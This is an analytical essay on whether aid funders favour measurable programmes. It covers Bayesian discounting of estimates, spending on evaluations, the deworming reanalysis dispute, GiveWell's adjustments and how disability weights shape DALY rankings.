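Adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior spread² + estimate ÷ error²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior spread² + 1 ÷ error²)

Suppose a funder scores two programmes by the good they do per dollar. Its prior for each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. One programme has been tested in careful trials, while the case for the other rests on a chain of guesses.

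| | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured programme | 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 4.2 |
| Speculative programme | 20 | 10 | 1% | 1.2 |

The speculative programme's raw estimate was four times the measured programme's, but after adjustment it is less than a third as large. With an error of 10, the raw estimate would have to be about 324 for the speculative programme to match the measured one. A funder who adjusts the estimates and chooses the measured programme is still maximising expected value, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment on the essay.

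Caution of this kind can lead a funder to choose only measured programmes. *How much do you believe your results*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical government that tests 1,000 simple programmes fairly precisely and 1,000 complicated ones roughly. The complicated programmes are one standard deviation better on average. But the rough tests are so poor at identifying the exceptional ones that, after properly discounting each result for its test's imprecision, the best-looking programme will very probably still be a simple one. So a funder that chooses only bed nets and vitamins isn't necessarily biased, and better tests of the complicated programmes may be a very good use of money.

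### Rare, huge successes

The discount is severe because a true value of 20 is practically impossible under a bell curve with a spread of 1, so the funder attributes nearly all of an estimate of 20 to error. Ord objected that the bell curve is the wrong shape for some problems, and supporters of hits-based giving would say that this includes their own problems.

Suppose instead that a small share of speculative programmes really are worth 20, and the rest follow the old prior. One of these successes is about six times as likely as an ordinary programme to produce the estimate of 20, given its error of 10.

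| Share of speculative programmes truly worth 20 | Adjusted value of the speculative programme |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.7 |

The measured programme stays at 4.2, because its precise estimate of 5 rules out a true value of 20. The speculative programme overtakes it once the share passes about 3 percent, and two careful funders could easily disagree about whether the share is 1 percent or 5 percent.

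A funder can allow for huge successes and still doubt a huge claim, because bolder claims often come with larger errors. In an example from Karnofsky's essay, the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the error is as large as the estimate. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. This result also depends on the bell curve, but a funder with a different prior still has to ask whether the person making the claim has any way of knowing whether it is true.

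### Beneficiaries who cannot complain

*Measurability is Doubly Important in Animal Advocacy* (Kaplan, 2025) gives a separate reason to favour measurement. Critics of measurement in human charities often propose putting the people a charity serves in charge of it, since those people know what they need and will notice if they don't get it. Chickens can't run an organisation or tell a campaigner that a new barn is no better than the old one. Without measured results, Kaplan argues, donors have only people's opinions of one another to go on, and good networkers may get the money.

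This is a strong argument for spending more on measurement, but a weaker one for funding whatever is already easy to measure, because hens also can't tell funders that an indicator was badly chosen. Kaplan calls for ways to track public concern for animals and the growth of institutions that could help them later, in addition to counting the animals affected.

### A test for bias

A cautious funder and a biased one may choose the same grants, so a test for bias has to separate the strength of the evidence from the ease of counting results. Caviola and colleagues suggest making a neglected quality easier to judge and seeing whether people change their minds. A funder could try this on its own staff, combined with the method Chang and colleagues used.

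In a test of this preference, programme officers would choose between pairs of grants with the same cost, the same expected number of deaths prevented and equally good supporting studies. The only difference would be that clinics could count the deaths prevented by one grant, while nobody could ever count those prevented by the other. The researcher would randomly choose which grant was countable. Officers would be told that neither grant could be changed or renewed, because otherwise the count would be useful for learning. If they still chose the countable grant 70 percent of the time, caution couldn't explain the preference. Repeating the test with a promise that nobody outside would see their choices would show how much of the preference comes from fear of critics.

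Other pairs would vary the strength of the evidence and keep the ease of counting the same. An officer with the prior used above should value an estimate of 5 at 4.2 if its error is 0.5, at 3 if the error is 1, and at 1.8 if the error is 2. An officer who marked the estimate down much further would be discounting weak evidence more than that prior justifies.

Officers could pass both tests and still be biased if their initial estimate of how much good hard-to-measure work does was too low. To check this, outside researchers could study grants that the funder only just approved, spending far more than usual to evaluate those with hard-to-measure results. If the barely approved reforms did twice as much good per dollar as the barely approved net programmes, the funder would have been setting the bar too high for reforms. The researchers would need a fair number of grants of each kind, since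 one lucky reform could produce the same gap.

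## How much money has followed measurability

The first claim in the charge of measurability bias is that resources follow measurability. Budgets and publication records can test this claim because they show what funders and researchers did, whereas staff who prefer countable grants in an experiment might not move much money in practice. For scale, the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, puts official aid at $215.1 billion in 2024 and $174.3 billion in 2025.

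### Spending on trials

In *Donors Weren't Spending a Lot on Evidence*, Gentili, Goldstein and Rao (2026) estimated that nine major donors spent less than 0.6 percent of their disbursements on rigorous evidence from 2010 to 2025, which is the figure Edwards cites. If every donor had spent 0.6 percent in 2024, the total would have been about $1.3 billion.

Most of the evaluations that agencies publish don't estimate impact. The Center for Global Development's *Taking Stock of Aid Agency Evaluations in Global Health* covers 299 evaluations from 2009 to 2014 of large health programmes run by five big funders, including USAID, DFID and the World Bank. Fewer than 10 percent were impact evaluations, and only five were randomized trials. Health is one of the easiest fields for running trials, so if trials had displaced other kinds of evaluation, they should make up a larger share of this sample.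 The reviewers also graded a random sample of 37 evaluations and found that most fell short of social science standards.

Later figures are similar. The Center for Global Development's *Better evaluation of aid spending could save hundreds of millions of dollars* (2022) says that just 10 percent of aid assessments are impact evaluations. The Center also reports that fewer than 5 percent of World Bank projects since 2010 have had an impact evaluation.

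Britain seems to be an exception. Crawfurd (2025), in *UK aid is ten times more scrutinised than other government spending*, used a new government registry to count evaluations by DFID and its successor, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Aid agencies account for 1.3 percent of government spending but 12.5 percent of its evaluations. Of their 205 evaluations, 132 (64 percent) estimated impact. This share is far above the international figure, perhaps because the registry leaves out many minor reviews that other counts include. It was 70 percent at DFID and 47 percent at the FCDO.

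Evaluators seem to favor sectors where results are easier to measure. The 2022 study found that transport, energy and civil society receive over a third of aid but only 7 percent of impact evaluations, so other aid gets more than six times as many evaluations per dollar. But the same figures are evidence against the idea that aid money has also moved to easily measured sectors, since donors were still putting over a third of it into these three. The three sectors may once have received even more, and figures for one period can't show whether trials drew money away from them.

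### What economists study

Trials have taken a much larger share of economists' attention than of donors' money. In *What does the development economics literature study the most?*, Leight used AI tools to classify 1,600 development papers published from 2021 to 2025 in leading general economics journals and the *Journal of Development Economics*. A quarter reported on trials. How that share has changed since McKenzie's count for 2015 varies considerably between groups of journals.

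| Journals | Trials as a share of development papers, 2015 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five general journals | 31% | 29% |
| Three other general journals | 44% | 28% |
| *Journal of Development Economics* | 13% | 25% |

In the top five economics journals, the growth in trials came before 2015. According to Duflo's figures, cited in McKenzie's *Have RCTs taken over development economics?* for the World Bank, these journals published 21 development papers in 2000, none of them trials, and 32 in 2015, ten of them trials. The number of other development papers rose from 21 to 22, so trials added to the research in these journals without shrinking the rest, although editors might have published more papers on economic growth if there had been no trials.

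Firms are the most common topic in Leight's sample, followed by labour, political economy, behavioural economics, and trade and macroeconomics, then health and education. Trials aren't a clear majority in any topic. The sample leaves out specialist journals in trade and macroeconomics, so it probably understates research on growth, the subject Pritchett thinks economists neglect.

McKenzie also looked at 53 younger members of BREAD, a network of development economists, to see whether trials had absorbed the best new talent. For the median member, trials made up 13 percent of published papers. Even among those who had published at least one trial, the median was 30 percent. Trials can take years of fieldwork, so they may take up a much larger share of an economist's time than of their papers. Still, these figures are evidence against the claim that younger development economists only study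 what they can randomize.

Economists' choice of countries shows more sign of convenience. Kenya, Uganda and Ghana get more research than their populations would suggest, while Nigeria gets less. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Mozambique get little relative to their number of very poor people. Data are probably easier to collect in the countries economists favor, but Leight's count covers research using all methods, so trials aren't the only possible cause of the pattern.

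For trials, then, the first claim is partly right about research and unproven about aid budgets.

### When evidence moved money

A cheap study can redirect a large budget, so low spending on trials doesn't prove that they had little influence. *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Michelle Rao, 2024) matched 128 evaluations of conditional cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean with governments' later spending on the same programmes. If budgets followed results, programmes with better results should have grown faster.

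In the study, a positive and statistically significant result was associated with only $1.65 million more in spending than a finding of no effect, which is less than 1 percent of the average annual change. Randomized trials had no more influence than other studies. Better results did predict higher spending if they came out within about four years of the year they measured, especially when the same party was still in power. This is good evidence that budgets seldom follow the results of evaluations. But every programme in the data had been evaluated, so the study can't show whether governments neglected programmes that nobody had measured.

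Karlan says in Statecraft's interview *How to Fix Foreign Aid* that his office at USAID, by its own count, moved about $1.7 billion towards programmes that were more effective or had strong evaluations. This was a small part of USAID's spending during his 27 months there, since the agency managed more than $35 billion in the 2024 fiscal year alone.

Congress had already decided how much USAID should spend on each sector and had given directions about countries. Karlan heard that these earmarks added up to about 150 to 170 percent of the agency's funds, which is possible because a dollar spent on evaluating a school programme can count towards both an education and a research earmark. Staff in each country then chose projects within their sector's budget. So most of the $1.7 billion probably moved from one education or livelihoods project to another, which makes it weak evidence for the claim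 that measurement draws money from governance to health.

A similar change has taken place within education. The Center for Global Development's *Are Aid Agencies Paying Attention to What Works in Education?* searched project documents for two teaching methods that have done well in trials. One groups pupils by what they already know instead of by age, and the other gives teachers structured lessons and support.

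| Funder | Period | Education projects that mention either method |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 2015–2019 | 12% |
| World Bank | 2020–2024 | 23% |
| World Bank | 2025 | 68% |
| Britain | Before 2020 | 8% |
| Britain | 2020–2025 | 38% |

The British figures cover three projects in the earlier period and 13 in the later one. Nearly all the British documents that mention a method also refer to the expert panel that recommended it, or to the panel's list of "smart buys", so the panel may well have influenced them. But a project that mentions a method may spend very little on it. Officials can also change a document to suit what their superiors want to read much faster than they can change what happens in a classroom.

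GiveWell's grants are the clearest case of money following a ranking. GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), compared with $397 million the year before and $197 million in 2023 (*Metrics Report 2024*). About 92 percent of the latest total went to health, nutrition and water, including 39 percent to malaria, and only 3 percent went to livelihoods. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its main donors had now committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work.

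The next table compares these sums with official aid. The last row uses the forecast in *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) that aid will fall another 6.9 percent in 2026, to about $162 billion. GiveWell's money comes from private donors, so the percentages show only its relative size.

| Money that followed evidence | Amount per year | Compared with official aid |
|---|---|---|
| Karlan's office, November 2022 to February 2025 | About $760 million | 0.35% of aid in 2024 |
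| GiveWell, 2024 | $397 million | 0.18% |
| GiveWell, 2025 | $427 million | 0.25% |
| Coefficient Giving's commitment, 2026–2028 | $1.5 billion | 0.9% of forecast aid in 2026 |

Donors who follow GiveWell's rankings clearly give to work with measurable results, as they intend to. But they don't fund only the programmes with the longest records. In 2025, 71 percent of GiveWell's money went outside its four top charity programmes, up from 24 percent the year before, though GiveWell attributes the change to what the top charities needed that year. It's also unclear what these donors would otherwise have funded. If a donor would have given to a local museum, following the rankings diverted no money from governance work in Africa.

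### Output indicators

Almost every aid project reports outputs, so if measurement has redirected very large sums, it probably did so through these routine counts. Natsios blames them for much of the growth of health programs in American aid, and DFID's country offices bid for budgets by promising results. But when every project has indicators, researchers can't compare projects that have them with projects that don't.

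The direction of any shift is also hard to predict. According to a commentary published by 3ie, much development finance still rewards activities, disbursements and outputs, while little of it depends on outcomes. Spending is the easiest thing for an agency to measure. A manager who has to spend $200 million by September may prefer one highway to 50 small health projects, even though evaluators rarely study highways. Pressure to report spending could therefore push money towards roads, while pressure to report the number of children reached pushes it towards vaccines. We can't tell from the available figures which pressure has been stronger, so for output indicators the first claim is plausible but largely untested.

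### What the cuts took away

When governments cut aid in 2025, they had to choose what to protect. American aid fell by 56.9 percent that year and accounted for three-quarters of the fall across all donors, according to IISD's *ODA in historic decline*. Kenny and Collinson's figures for new American commitments by fiscal year allow a comparison between health and other kinds of aid. The "everything else" row is the total minus the main health and humanitarian accounts.

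| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main global health account | $11.5 billion | $7.7 billion | −33% |
| Two main humanitarian accounts | $13.5 billion | $5.4 billion | −60% |
| Everything else | $23.8 billion | $13.4 billion | −44% |
| Total | $48.8 billion | $26.5 billion | −46% |

Health did better than average, as the critics would predict, but still lost a third of its new money. Humanitarian aid did worst, although relief agencies can count the people they feed and often see whether death rates fall. So measurability can't have been the main factor in what survived.

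Foreign policy seems to explain more. USAID's commitments to Egypt, Pakistan and Jordan fell by 15 percent or less, while its combined commitments to Zimbabwe, Burma, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Yemen and Syria fell by about three-quarters. Britain, which is reducing aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, has made similar choices. The Center for Global Development's *Will Burnham's Reform Agenda Come to International Development?* reports cuts of around 90 percent in direct funding for Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania, while Ukraine, Sudan, Palestine and Lebanon keep all of theirs. Researchers ran many of the best-known trials in Kenya, so Britain is largely withdrawing from a country where it has unusually good evidence about what works.

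Annual totals also don't show the damage to programmes with strong results. USAID's commitments for malaria rose over the fiscal year, yet GiveWell found urgent gaps in malaria work after the government stopped projects and froze payments. GiveWell made 25 emergency grants totalling $53 million in response to the cuts, two-thirds of it for preventing or treating malaria. The $53 million was about 1.4 percent of the fall in the American health account.

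Spending on evidence is falling too. Edwards notes that USAID, one of its two biggest funders, is gone, and that the other, the FCDO, faces major cuts. The economist Nancy Qian warns in Kellogg Insight's *Foreign Aid at a Crossroads* (2026) that the American cancellations risked destroying the monitoring and data systems donors need to tell good programmes from bad ones. Donors who were simply drawn to measurement would have had good reason to protect these systems.

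### Records that would settle more

DFID's reforms offer a better test of output indicators than the cuts do. Before looking at budgets, researchers could score each type of project by how easily a donor can count its results. They could then compare DFID's spending before and after 2010 with spending by similar donors that didn't make offices bid for money. If easily counted work rose from 40 to 55 percent of DFID's budget, and from 40 to 50 percent at the other donors, the reforms would explain about five points of DFID's increase. Researchers would have to treat epidemics and wars separately, because these change what donors fund for reasons unrelated to measurement. They should also track staff, since an agency can keep its governance budget while moving its best people to health.

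For rankings, an agency could record what each office planned to fund before seeing the evidence and what it funded afterwards. Karlan's office reviewed awards of more than $100 million before approval, and that review would have been a good time to keep such a record. For the education projects, researchers need the budget for each part of a project and some classroom visits. The Center for Global Development plans to study actual spending next.

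Even complete spending records wouldn't show whether the money did less good. In *Bracing for Impact*, Wickstead and Ritchie (2026) want to compare donors by the impact of their spending, but they have no measure that works across different sectors, so they are developing a way to compare how well donors design their projects.

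## The deworming dispute and how firm measured evidence is

A donor who follows measured results still has to decide how much to trust them. Deworming pills came near the top of Dhaliwal and colleagues' ranking of ways to keep children in school, and for years GiveWell recommended charities that hand them out. Most of the evidence for lasting benefits comes from a single trial in Kenya, which researchers have argued about for more than a decade.

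More than a quarter of the world's people have intestinal worms or schistosomiasis, a related parasitic disease. Most infections are light and may cause no symptoms, but heavy ones can lead to anaemia, pain and listlessness. Screening a child costs four to ten times as much as treatment, so the World Health Organization recommends giving pills to every child in places where worms are common.

### Seventy-five schools in Busia

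In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) studied 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. The Dutch charity running the programme couldn't afford to start in every school at once, so the economists divided the schools into three groups of 25. Group 1 got pills and lessons on avoiding worms from 1998, Group 2 from 1999 and Group 3 from 2001. Field workers visited without warning and recorded which pupils were present.

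| Share of pupils present | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to March 1999 | 84.1% (treated) | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| March to November 1999 | 71.3% (treated) | 71.7% (treated) | 66.3% |

The figures cover boys of all ages and girls under 13, because the programme was not intended for older girls. Treated schools were 9.3 points ahead in the first year and about 5 points in the second.

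Worms spread through soil and water, so treating one child also protects others. A trial that gives deworming pills to half of each class will understate the benefit, because the other half catches fewer worms too. Miguel and Kremer avoided this by treating whole schools. They also checked whether pupils did better when more children at nearby schools had taken the pills. They concluded that these spillovers had cut moderate and heavy infections in the area by 23 percentage points and raised attendance by 2 points.

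They estimated that, counting the spillovers, the programme raised a treated child's attendance by 7.5 percentage points, which eliminated about a quarter of absences. An extra year of schooling cost $3.50, far less than with other methods. However, pupils did no better in exams.

### What the coding errors changed

3ie later paid epidemiologists in London to check the study, and Miguel and Kremer gave them the data and code. Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015), in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, followed the original methods and found four coding errors, rounding mistakes and mislabelled results. The most serious error affected the spillover estimates. The code should have counted pupils at every school within six kilometres, but it counted only those at the nearest 12.

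| Effect on attendance, in percentage points | Original (standard error) | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated schools compared with untreated ones | 5.1 (2.2) | 5.7 (1.4) |
| Spillover from other schools | 2.0 (1.3) | −1.7 (3.0) |
| Total for treated pupils | 7.5 (2.7) | 3.9 (3.2) |

The simple comparison between schools became slightly stronger, but the total effect nearly halved and was no longer statistically significant. The original paper's finding of less anaemia in treated schools also turned out not to be significant.

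Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, accepted the corrections but not the new total. They argued that the corrected estimate for schools three to six kilometres away is so imprecise that it overwhelms the other estimates, so researchers should leave it out of the total. Within three kilometres, the spillover effect on attendance is still positive, though significant only at the 10 percent level.

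GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015) largely sided with Miguel and Kremer, reasoning that they would have ignored the more distant schools if they had caught the error before publication. That is plausible, but researchers can more easily find an effect if they choose which distances to count after seeing the results, which also worried GiveWell. The gain in treated schools remained after the corrections, but the evidence that untreated schools benefited is much weaker than the original paper claimed.

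Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) add in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that they had been sharing the data and updated tables with other scholars since 2007. Apparently, none of those scholars thought the differences were worth publishing.

### Splitting the trial by year

In a companion paper of the same name, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) analysed the data with methods more familiar to epidemiologists. The argument over this paper was mainly about choices of analysis, not mistakes. Taking each year separately, they found treated schools 5.5 points ahead in 1998 (95 percent confidence interval −1.5 to 12.4) and 2.2 points ahead in 1999 (−4.0 to 8.3), but neither difference was statistically significant.

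Combining the years in a regression produced a strong effect, larger than the effect in either year alone. Davey and colleagues distrusted this result because the regression partly compares Group 2 with itself before and after treatment, when other things may have changed too. They also noticed that the relationship between attendance and the number of observations at a school differed between treated and untreated schools, and they couldn't explain why. About a fifth of the planned visits in 1999 never happened. They concluded that the trial offers some evidence of better attendance, but with a "high risk of bias".

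Hicks and colleagues replied that splitting the trial in two makes a real effect much harder to detect. They also objected that Davey and colleagues had counted Group 2 as treated from the start of 1999, although the pills didn't arrive until March, and had given small and large schools equal weight. Their best answer was to drop Group 2. Group 1 had pills in both years and Group 3 in neither, so the two groups can be compared directly, without a before-and-after comparison. The gap between them was 5.9 points (p = 0.036).

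This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that killing worms caused the gain. Nobody got a placebo, and the field workers knew which schools had the programme. Miguel and Kremer had also assigned every third school on a list to each group instead of drawing lots. Pupils may have come to school more because of the health lessons or the extra attention. This explanation is more plausible because the pills didn't clearly make the children healthier.

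### Why reviews of the same kind of trial disagreed

Many other trials have measured children's health after deworming. The Cochrane and Campbell organisations publish systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question that meet set criteria. Cochrane's 2015 review found "substantial evidence" that treating everyone does not improve average nutrition, cognition, school performance or survival (quoted in de Silva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015, *Cochrane Reviews on Deworming and the Right to a Healthy, Worm-Free Life*). A Campbell review of 47 trials and more than a million children also found little or no effect on growth, attention or attendance.

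In *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, Welch, Ghogomu and colleagues (2019) followed up that Campbell review by requesting data on individual children, to see whether those with the most worms gained more. They obtained the data for only 19 of 41 eligible trials, and fewer than 1,000 of the children had heavy infections. The average effect was again close to zero, and there was too little evidence on heavily infected children to say with much confidence whether they gained more.

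*Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its co-authors included Miguel and Kremer, who had a stake in the answer. The team included five studies that Cochrane's analysis had left out, some because the original papers didn't report a standard error, even though a reader could calculate one. It also took different estimates, often more precise, from eight other studies.

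| Review | Average weight gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 2019 (nine trials with individual data) | 0.05 kg | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Cochrane, 2019 | 0.11 kg | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Croke and colleagues, all trials | 0.14 kg | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Croke and colleagues, where at least 20% have worms | 0.15 kg | 0.07 to 0.24 |

The Cochrane figures come from *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article on treating tropical diseases. *A positive consequence* points out how far the estimates have converged, with Cochrane's best estimate 30 grams below Croke and colleagues'. The two reviews seem opposed mainly because one interval just includes zero and the other doesn't.

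Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, explains much of this. Suppose deworming adds 0.14 kg. A trial with a standard error of 0.1 kg, smaller than in most of these trials, would fail to find a significant effect about seven times in ten. A reviewer who counted such trials as evidence of no benefit would be wrong, and leaving out usable studies makes the problem worse.

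The benefit is also harder to detect when uninfected children are treated, because including them lowers the average gain. In trials that treated only children known to have worms, the average weight gain was about 0.65 kg, though only four estimates support this figure. If one child in five is infected, treating everyone would raise the average weight by just 0.13 kg.

Statistical power doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the upper end of the Campbell interval is below Croke and colleagues' best estimate. Welch and colleagues couldn't get individual data from many older trials, which may have included more heavily infected children. So the pills may do more where infections are heavy and very little where they are light.

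Croke and colleagues estimate that $1,000 spent on deworming where worms are common adds about 145 kg of weight across all the children treated, compared with 6 kg for school meals. But GiveWell recommended deworming mainly because of what happened to the Kenyan pupils when they grew up, rather than the weight gain of about 150 grams per child.

### Earnings up to twenty years later

Because Group 3 had to wait, pupils in the other groups got two to three more years of deworming on average. Researchers have surveyed a sample of the pupils repeatedly since. In *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (2021), Hamory, Miguel and colleagues reported that the extra years of treatment raised consumption by 14 percent and hourly earnings by 13 percent. Most of the gains went to men and to people who were older when the programme began. The estimate for consumption narrowly missed significance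 at the usual 5 percent level.

The gains also look smaller in later surveys.

| Time since the programme | Gain in earnings | Gain in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 26% | |
| About 15 years | 7% | 35% |
| About 20 years | 4% | 9% |

These estimates are imprecise, so some or all of the decline could be noise. The average effect is more puzzling, because it's hard to see how pills that add 150 grams of body weight and don't improve exam results could raise income by around a tenth.

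Hicks and colleagues point to other evidence of lasting benefits. In Uganda, children who had more years of deworming scored better in reading and arithmetic seven or eight years later. A campaign against hookworm in the American South in the early 1900s appears to have raised the adult income of treated children by 17 percent, though the campaign wasn't randomized. GiveWell still concluded in 2018, in a passage quoted in Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*, that the evidence on long-term development was "resting primarily on one series of experiments", the one that began in Busia.

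Cochrane's 2015 review left out the long-term follow-ups. GiveWell objected that excluding studies whose control group is eventually treated rules out almost all long-term research, because ethics often requires researchers to treat everyone in the end. The reviewers therefore had many trials on weight, which researchers can measure within a year, but hardly any on income, which mattered most to GiveWell's case.

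### How GiveWell discounted the result

GiveWell had good reason to be careful, because it had already found errors in a published estimate of deworming's cost per DALY. GiveWell (2016) also said that deciding what to recommend had been no easier than interpreting the research.

GiveWell's main safeguard was a "replicability adjustment", which reduces a measured effect to allow for the chance that the study is wrong. For deworming, GiveWell kept only 13 percent of the measured effect. *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (GiveWell, 2020) gives three reasons for a steep discount: there is little good evidence, nobody knows quite how the pills would raise income, and the effect is surprisingly large. A working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, also tries to estimate the income gain indirectly, from deworming's effects on nutrition, cognition and years of schooling.

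The formula from Karnofsky's essay shows how a careful funder could arrive at such a discount. Suppose a funder expects deworming to raise income by 1 percent, with a spread of 1 percentage point, because the pills have small effects on health. The funder then sees an estimate of 11 percent, with an error of 5 percentage points. The formula adjusts this estimate to 1.4 percent, about 13 percent of the measured gain. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the discount depends heavily on what the funder expected beforehand.

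GiveWell made a second large adjustment because worms are much rarer in most places today than they were in Busia, where floods in 1998 had made infections unusually heavy. It considered this external validity problem a better reason for doubt than anything in the 2015 reanalyses. In one version of its model, the adjustment averaged about 12 percent for the charity Deworm the World.

| Step | Gain in income |
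|---|---|
| Average measured effect in Busia | 11% |
| After keeping 13% because the result may be wrong | 1.4% |
| After keeping 12% because infections are lighter | 0.17% |

Less than a sixtieth of the original effect remains, but the pills are so cheap that even this can justify their cost. Suppose a treated child grows up to earn $1,000 a year and gains 0.17 percent, or $1.70 a year, for 40 years, starting ten years after treatment. Discounted at 4 percent a year, that gain is worth about $23 today. Three treatments at 77 cents each, GiveWell's estimate for African countries, cost $2.31, or about a tenth of the benefit.

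The estimate therefore depends heavily on GiveWell's choice to keep 13 percent. If it had kept 5 percent, the benefit in this example would be about four times the cost, and if it had kept 30 percent, about 23 times. Reasonable people could defend either figure, and further analysis of the Busia data is unlikely to settle which is right.

### Later corrections

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities, criticised GiveWell for assuming that the income gains would stay constant throughout a person's working life. It estimated that the gains shrink by 12 percent a year, which would put many of the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar of ten times the value of giving cash. In the example above, a gain that started twice as large and shrank at this rate would be worth about $14 instead of $23.

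GiveWell accepted part of the criticism. Cohen (2023) explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* how GiveWell added an adjustment for gains that fade, and credits the institute for prompting the change.

At one time, four of GiveWell's top charities did deworming, according to a SoGive review posted on the EA Forum. GiveWell removed them all in August 2022, when it limited the list to programmes it was highly confident would do a lot of good. It continued to consider deworming for its other grants. The June 2025 list had no deworming charity.

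GiveWell never accepted the trial's result without discounting it, so deworming is a poor example of a funder trusting numbers too readily. But it weakens the idea that funders of measured programmes rely on evidence while funders of reform rely on judgement. A donor who gave to deworming was making a bet much like hits-based giving, with a small chance of a large gain at a low price. A funder willing to make that bet should be equally willing to consider a cheap proposal to improve a tax office, if the proposal still looks good after a similar discount.

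The trial did give GiveWell a measured effect to start from, though GiveWell discounted most of it, and data that critics could reanalyse. A tax reform might not provide either. The epidemiologists found the coding errors because Miguel and Kremer shared their files.

### Could another trial settle it?

A new trial could reduce the uncertainty, but its size would depend on the effect it had to detect. The table shows how many adults researchers would need to survey for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 1 for annual income on a logarithmic scale, which is about the variation found in many poor countries.

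| Effect the trial has to detect | Gain in income | Adults needed |
|---|---|---|
| The full Busia effect | 11% | 2,600 |
| The Busia effect, adjusted for lighter infections | 1.3% | 180,000 |
| The effect GiveWell expects after both adjustments | 0.17% | 11 million |

These numbers are too low, because pupils at the same school tend to be alike and each extra pupil therefore adds less information. No realistic trial could directly confirm the average gain that GiveWell's recommendation relied on. A trial in a place where worms are as common as they were in Busia in 1998 could test whether the original effect was real, and GiveWell could then raise or lower its 13 percent. But researchers would have to find such a place where nobody is already handing out deworming pills, then wait at least ten years for the children to start earning.

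## Ranking health programmes by disability-adjusted life years

A trial can show how much weight children gain from deworming pills, but a health ministry also has to compare that gain with the benefit of preventing malaria or blindness. This requires a common unit, usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life.

The World Bank commissioned the first global study of disease burden in 1992, for its 1993 World Development Report, *Investing in Health*. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) carried it out with more than 100 scientists, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*. They estimated the health lost to over 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions, and the Bank used the results to recommend packages of cost-effective treatments.

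### One formula for death and illness

Leaving out refinements, the formula is:

DALYs = (deaths × years each person had left) + (people ill × disability weight × years ill)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. A programme's benefit is the number of DALYs it averts.

Suppose $10,000 can either prevent one death at age 40 or save three people from going blind at 40, and everyone involved would then live to 85. Preventing the death averts 45 DALYs, at $222 each. The cost per DALY of preventing blindness depends on the disability weight assigned to it.

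| Weight for blindness | DALYs averted by preventing three cases | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (early studies) | 81 | $123 |
| 0.338 (a later WHO figure) | 46 | $219 |
| 0.187 (2013 global study) | 25 | $396 |

With the early weight, preventing blindness is clearly more cost-effective. With the 2013 weight, it costs nearly twice as much per DALY averted as preventing the death, although the disease, the treatment and its price are the same.

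### Why the weight for blindness fell

*Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) describes the original method, which sorted disabilities into six classes of severity. A panel of public health experts assigned a weight to each class. For a 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals compared, for example, extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of disabled people. Critics objected to this method and to leaving such judgements to professionals.

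For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) instead surveyed the public, with 13,902 respondents in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and another 16,328 online. Each respondent read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. The more the respondents agreed, the more the two conditions probably differed in severity.

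The word "healthier" seems to have made a big difference. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* reports that many people thought blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. The weight for blindness fell from 0.6 to 0.195. An update three years later put it at 0.187, with an uncertainty interval of 0.124 to 0.260, so sampling error can't explain the fall. Salomon and colleagues suggest part of the fall came from asking about health rather than welfare in general.

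Small changes in the descriptions also matter. The first description of complete deafness left out the difficulty of communicating and relating to other people. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) added this in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, and the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. This moved deafness from about a sixth as bad as blindness to slightly worse than blindness.

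Asking who is healthier can't show how any condition compares with death, so the researchers also asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. Only online respondents answered these questions, and 93 percent of the online sample had been through higher education. Villagers in Bangladesh, who had helped to decide how blindness compares with neck pain, therefore had no say in how blindness compares with death.

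People in different countries largely agreed on which conditions are worse. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But people can agree on the order and still disagree about how much worse one condition is than another. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* compared 226 weights from a survey of 37,318 people with the global weights, and 55 differed by more than a factor of two. Doubling the weight of 0.187 would put blindness ahead again in the example above.

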